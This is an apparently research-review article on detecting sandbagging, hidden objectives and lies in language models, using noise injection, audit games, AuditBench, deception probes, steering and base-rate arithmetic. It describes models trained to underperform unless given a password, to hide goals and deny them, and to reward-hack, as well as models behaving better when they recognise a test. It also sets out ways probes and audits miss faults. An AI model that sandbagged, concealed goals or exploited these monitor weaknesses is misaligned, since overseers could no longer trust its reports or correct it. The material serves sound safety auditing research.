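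Noise contains no information about arithmetic, so a large gain is good evidence that the ability was already in the model. Small gains are weaker evidence because the ratio takes the best of about 500 runs, so chance alone will push it above 1 for an honest model. The highest honest ratio (1.14) is also close to the lowest sandbagging ratio (1.18). Tice and colleagues think the gains are distinctive enough to use without an honest model for comparison, but this seems safe only for the larger gains.

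### A blind audit of five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested several methods in a game between two opposing teams. One team prepared five models, and the other had to work out which were sandbagging. Two models, "Cedar" and "Oak", were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tests unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak did so only on hacking puzzles. The three honest models included one that overused double negatives and one that switched languages while reasoning.

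The auditors spent 160 hours on a first phase in which they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

Their deception probes had suggested the opposite. The probes came from activations recorded while a model pretended to be honest or dishonest. On Cedar, they gave high scores across many tests. After the game, the researchers found that supplying the password lowered these scores, as it should. But double negatives raised the scores of an honest model. The probes were no use on Oak, whose scores didn't rise when it was sandbagging. The auditors could see some of these problems and didn't rely on the probes much. This was a mistake in Cedar's case, though it's hard to see how they could have known.

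In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models. They trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question, then measured how much it improved on the rest of the test. Cedar improved so much that they identified it as sandbagging. They ran out of time to try this on hacking puzzles, so they trained Oak on other tasks instead. Oak didn't get better at the puzzles, and their confidence that it was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. In the end, they classified two of the five models correctly.

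The researchers later found that training on a solved hacking puzzle would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while supplying the password raises it by only 13. The password may not unlock everything, but much of the gain from training may be new performance rather than something Oak had been hiding. Honest models improved too, in one case by 10 points on hard science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models approached a perfect score because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. This matters a great deal if the auditor wants to accuse the model of sandbagging, but not if the aim is to measure what the model can do with some help.

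Noise did much worse here than in the original experiments. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it wasn't, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If both sets of ratios are roughly normal, a randomly chosen sandbagged test has a higher ratio than a randomly chosen normal one only about 66% of the time. Cedar and Oak had learned to imitate a weaker model rather than to follow an instruction to fail, which may leave less for the noise to disrupt. The study had ten models across a practice game and the real one, and a single team of auditors, so Taylor and colleagues don't claim to have measured any method's error rate.

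### Hidden behaviours in 56 models

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses.

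With chat alone, the agent guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool had a second model write many text openings for the audited model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the audited model. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time following up these false confessions. However, steering with a vector computed from prompts that tend to produce confessions was one of the two most useful tools that used the model's internals.

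Sparse autoencoder features, which are passive, helped little on average, but they did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the features. Features about AI governance were active on generic questions, so the agent asked about that topic, and the model's answers confirmed the suspicion. But two tools that used only prompts found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

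The results depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behaviour. On models trained on documents describing the behaviour, with the milder training against confessing, tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so these results don't measure the rate of false accusations, though an agent with ten guesses would presumably have made at least one against a model with no planted behaviour.

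### Probes for lying

The probes in the sandbagging game followed a 2025 design by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) explain in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that the training examples come in pairs. The system prompt tells the model to be honest in one example and deceptive in the other, but the model's reply is the same unfinished true statement in both. The probe learns to tell the two apart from the activations on the reply, so it can't rely on differences in wording.

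On role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, the original probe had an AUC of 0.964 in a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio used the same method in an 8-billion-parameter model and got 0.706. Size may explain the difference. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that probes were no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but over 90% accurate in the best larger ones. They also found about 20 to 100 separate directions that encode deception, depending on the model, so a probe can be accurate without using the direction that matters for the model's behaviour.

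Other results suggest that these probes partly detect style. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found that the published probes often had high false-alarm rates on honest texts with features common in deception. Among 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the wording of the system prompt used for training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the choice of data or layer.

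In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with more varied training data. They collected 163,016 conversations, half of them containing a false statement that the conversation contradicts. They then tested the probes on eight models that had each learned a hidden goal and learned to deny it. No one could spot these lies by reading, because a model without the goal could truthfully give the same denial. After each denial, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

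The probe's AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last. These are strong results for a probe trained on a different kind of lie. But measuring the probability the model assigned to admitting the lie worked equally well on the typical model, with a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of the study's best probes.

One of the eight models steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only if the system prompt described them as enterprise users. With a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise users but only 2% of its denials to free users, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. That may be right, but a probe can respond only to what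 is active on the audit's prompts, so an auditor who tested only the free version would have cleared a model with a real fault. Similarly, the AUC for the model that scored 0.63 rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

Probes also did well at catching AI agents that secretly worked on a harmful side task. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a language model reading the agent's actions did. The researchers set the thresholds on the test data, so the margin could be smaller in practice.

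A probe can detect a lie even if the probe's direction doesn't cause the lie. *AgentDecept* (2026) probed the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it read what Google's Gemini had done as an agent. The probe detected Gemini's falsifications with an AUC of 0.979. GLM had taken no part in the deception, so its activations can't have caused it.

### Steering as a check on a probe

An auditor can test whether a direction drives a behaviour by steering along it, but the result can be just as hard to interpret as a correlation. Bajwa and Poesio used the same directions to detect deception and to steer the model. They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moved the average honest activation to the average deceptive one. On one set of scenarios, a logistic regression probe separated lies from honest replies with an AUC above 0.95, but adding its direction to the activations on honest conversations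 made the model slightly *less* likely to call them deceptive.

Steering with the difference between the two averages worked better. It strongly shifted the model's judgment of conversations like those in the training data, but had much less effect on its judgment of new kinds of conversation. It hardly changed what the model itself wrote. On new scenarios, no direction at any strength moved a judge's deception rating by more than 1.4 points on a ten-point scale, though each average rating was based on only 24 responses. Whether steering worked therefore depends on whether the auditor cares about how the model judges a conversation or how it behaves in one.

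The effect of steering on a behaviour can also reverse as the steering gets stronger. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports attempts to reduce fabrication by subtracting a deception direction from the activations. The average deception score without steering was 6.2.

| Direction subtracted | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructed lies, end of the prompt | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
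| From instructed lies, response | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10.9 |
| From spontaneous lies, end of the prompt | 1.4 | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| From spontaneous lies, response | 2.3 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Six random directions (range) | 4.5–7.0 | 4.1–10.5 | 3.1–11.8 |

At a strength of 0.5, every deception direction reduced the score by more than any random direction did. At 1.5, the direction taken from the model's own spontaneous lies made fabrication nearly six times as common by this measure. An auditor who tried only the strongest setting would have concluded that the direction prevents lying. At a strength of 1, the score had already tripled but the text was still almost fully coherent, so checking for gibberish would not have caught the problem. The random directions also matter, because some of them nearly doubled the score.

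Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, compared activations, behaviour and steering in the same agents. They fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model on different proportions of examples of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task, and calculated a "reward-hack" score from the model's activations. The agents played a text game in which they could choose an easy grader or falsely claim to have finished.

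| Share of reward-hacking examples | Average activation score | Share of actions that exploited the game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| All | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The version with the highest score exploited the game in only 1.9% of its actions. The score's training helps explain this. It comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the fully fine-tuned version from the harmless one, so the classifier learned to recognise the fine-tuning, whatever the agent did. Across steps from all the versions, the score still predicted whether the next action would be an exploit, with an AUC of 0.769.

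Wilhelm and Kao then subtracted the corresponding direction from the activations. The versions trained on 10% and 50% reward-hacking examples chose the easy grader less often and made fewer false claims. This suggests that the direction affects behaviour in at least some versions, even though its average activation is a poor guide to which version behaves worst. Wilhelm and Kao compared steered agents only with unsteered ones, so adding random directions as a control would make the evidence stronger. They report selected settings and say the effect was not universal.

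Developers have begun to use steering to check their own tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it suppressed internal signs that the model knew it was being tested, then measured the model's behaviour again. A probe could have detected this awareness but not shown whether it affected the behaviour. If behaviour gets worse under this kind of steering, the model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test, or the steering may have damaged something else, such as its caution. Steering with random directions of the same size is a partial control. A more realistic test that the model doesn't recognise, run without steering, would be a better one.

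### Compute and access

Suppose an auditor wants to examine 384 attention heads, the number in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. An ordinary run records every head at once, so a probe needs 2,000 runs, one per prompt, however many heads there are. Patching needs a separate run for each head and pair, which comes to 384,000 runs.

| Measurement | Computation | What the auditor needs |
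|---|---|---|
| Probe | 2,000 forward passes | Recorded activations and labelled examples |
| Attribution patching | 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes | Activations and gradients |
| Steering along one direction at five strengths, with five random directions as controls | 30,000 generated responses to 1,000 prompts | The ability to change activations during a run |
| Activation patching | 384,000 patched passes, plus 2,000 ordinary ones | The same |
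| Noise injection, as Tice and colleagues did it | About 500,000 answers to 1,000 questions | The ability to change the weights, but not to read them |
| Susceptibilities | About 77 million forward passes, plus the sampler's own steps | Weights, gradients and a sample of the training data |

A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching needs the equivalent of 4,000 forward passes, about a hundredth of the computation needed for full patching.

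The last row of the table follows from a formula in *Structural Inference*. The cost of susceptibilities is about

$$mC(T + kF),$$

where $m$ is the number of components, $C$ is the number of sampled sets of weights (around 100), $T$ is the cost of a training step, $k$ is the number of datasets, and $F$ is the cost of a forward pass. Treating each of the 2,000 prompts as a dataset gives $384 \times 100 \times 2{,}000$ forward passes. For all 384 heads and the researchers' own datasets, the actual bill was around $2,000 for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. The clustering experiments in *Towards Spectroscopy* used between 16 and 40 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs at once, but no one recorded for how long.

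Patching every head of Pythia-410M takes 384,000 forward passes, which would cost less than 20 cents in total. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with prompts of 100 tokens the total is about $3\times10^{16}$ operations. A GPU that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second and costs $2 an hour would finish in about five minutes. Patching Pythia-1.4B the same way would cost about 60 cents. Real software is less efficient, but even at ten times these prices, there would be little reason to settle for a correlation to save money.

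The saving matters when there are many combinations to test. Llama 3.3 70B has 5,120 heads, and patching them one at a time on the same 1,000 pairs would cost about $400 by the same arithmetic. Patching every combination of two heads, which may be necessary to find backups, would cost about a million dollars. A pass over a 20,000-token transcript also costs at least 200 times as much as a pass over 100 tokens.

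Passive methods can still need a lot of compute. Probes add almost none, particularly for monitoring a model in use, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Susceptibilities need the most of any method in the table, but the relevant comparison is with retraining. For the 3-million-parameter transformer, they took about 500 times as much compute as training did. According to *Patterning*, the compute needed for susceptibilities grows in proportion to a model's size, while the compute needed to train it optimally grows with the square of its size. If so, and if the number of components stayed the same, the two would be equal at about 1.5 billion parameters. With 384 heads instead of 16, they would be equal at about 36 billion. For models larger than that, sampling would take less compute than a single retraining run, and each extra dataset would add much less than another run.

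People's time can cost more than any of this. The auditors in the sandbagging game spent 240 hours on five models and still didn't get to the one training run that would probably have exposed Oak.

### Rare faults

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if the fault is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of responses with the fault, $r$ the share of faulty responses that a probe flags, and $f$ the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. The proportion of alarms that are real is

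$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The probe in *AgentDecept*, with its AUC of 0.979, caught 56.8% of falsifications at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns. At a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is a lie and that these rates apply to single responses. These are the results for 100,000 responses:

| Threshold | Lies caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
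|---|---|---|---|
| 2% false-alarm rate | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

The stricter threshold halves the false alarms but catches two thirds fewer lies, so a smaller share of its alarms are real. Even if a probe caught every lie, only 4.8% of its alarms would be real at a 2% false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real, a probe that catches 57% of lies would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.06%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, an auditor would have to run the probe on more than 5,000 honest responses with no false alarms.

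In the reward-hacking study, exploits made up 2.5% of the next actions. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest risk, as predicted from activations alone, caught 68% of the exploits. Auditors would have to check about 12 flagged steps for each exploit they found, but they would find exploits at more than three times the rate of checking steps at random.

An intervention can narrow the list further. Suppose a follow-up test confirms 90% of real lies and 5% of false alarms. Applied to the 2,055 responses flagged at the 2% threshold, it would leave about 51 lies and 100 false alarms, so about a third of the remaining responses would be lies. If the follow-up means patching each of 384 heads, it takes about 790,000 passes for the flagged responses and 38 million for all responses. But the follow-up would not test the 43 lies that the probe missed. It would also confirm more than 5% of false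 alarms if the two tests share a weakness, for example because the follow-up steers along the probe's direction.

It is easier to detect whether a whole model is faulty. If a fault raised the alarm rate from 2% to 57%, a few dozen responses would be enough to notice, provided that the errors were independent. Often they are not. For example, a model that overuses double negatives will set off the same false alarm repeatedly, and collecting more responses will only make the auditor more confident of the wrong answer.

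Some faults appear only after a rare trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, an auditor needs about 30,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Until then, a probe has nothing to detect. Adding noise or steering the model might expose the fault without the trigger, which no passive measurement can do. The auditor then has to show that the intervention didn't create the behaviour, and the most convincing way is to find an ordinary prompt that produces it in the unaltered model.
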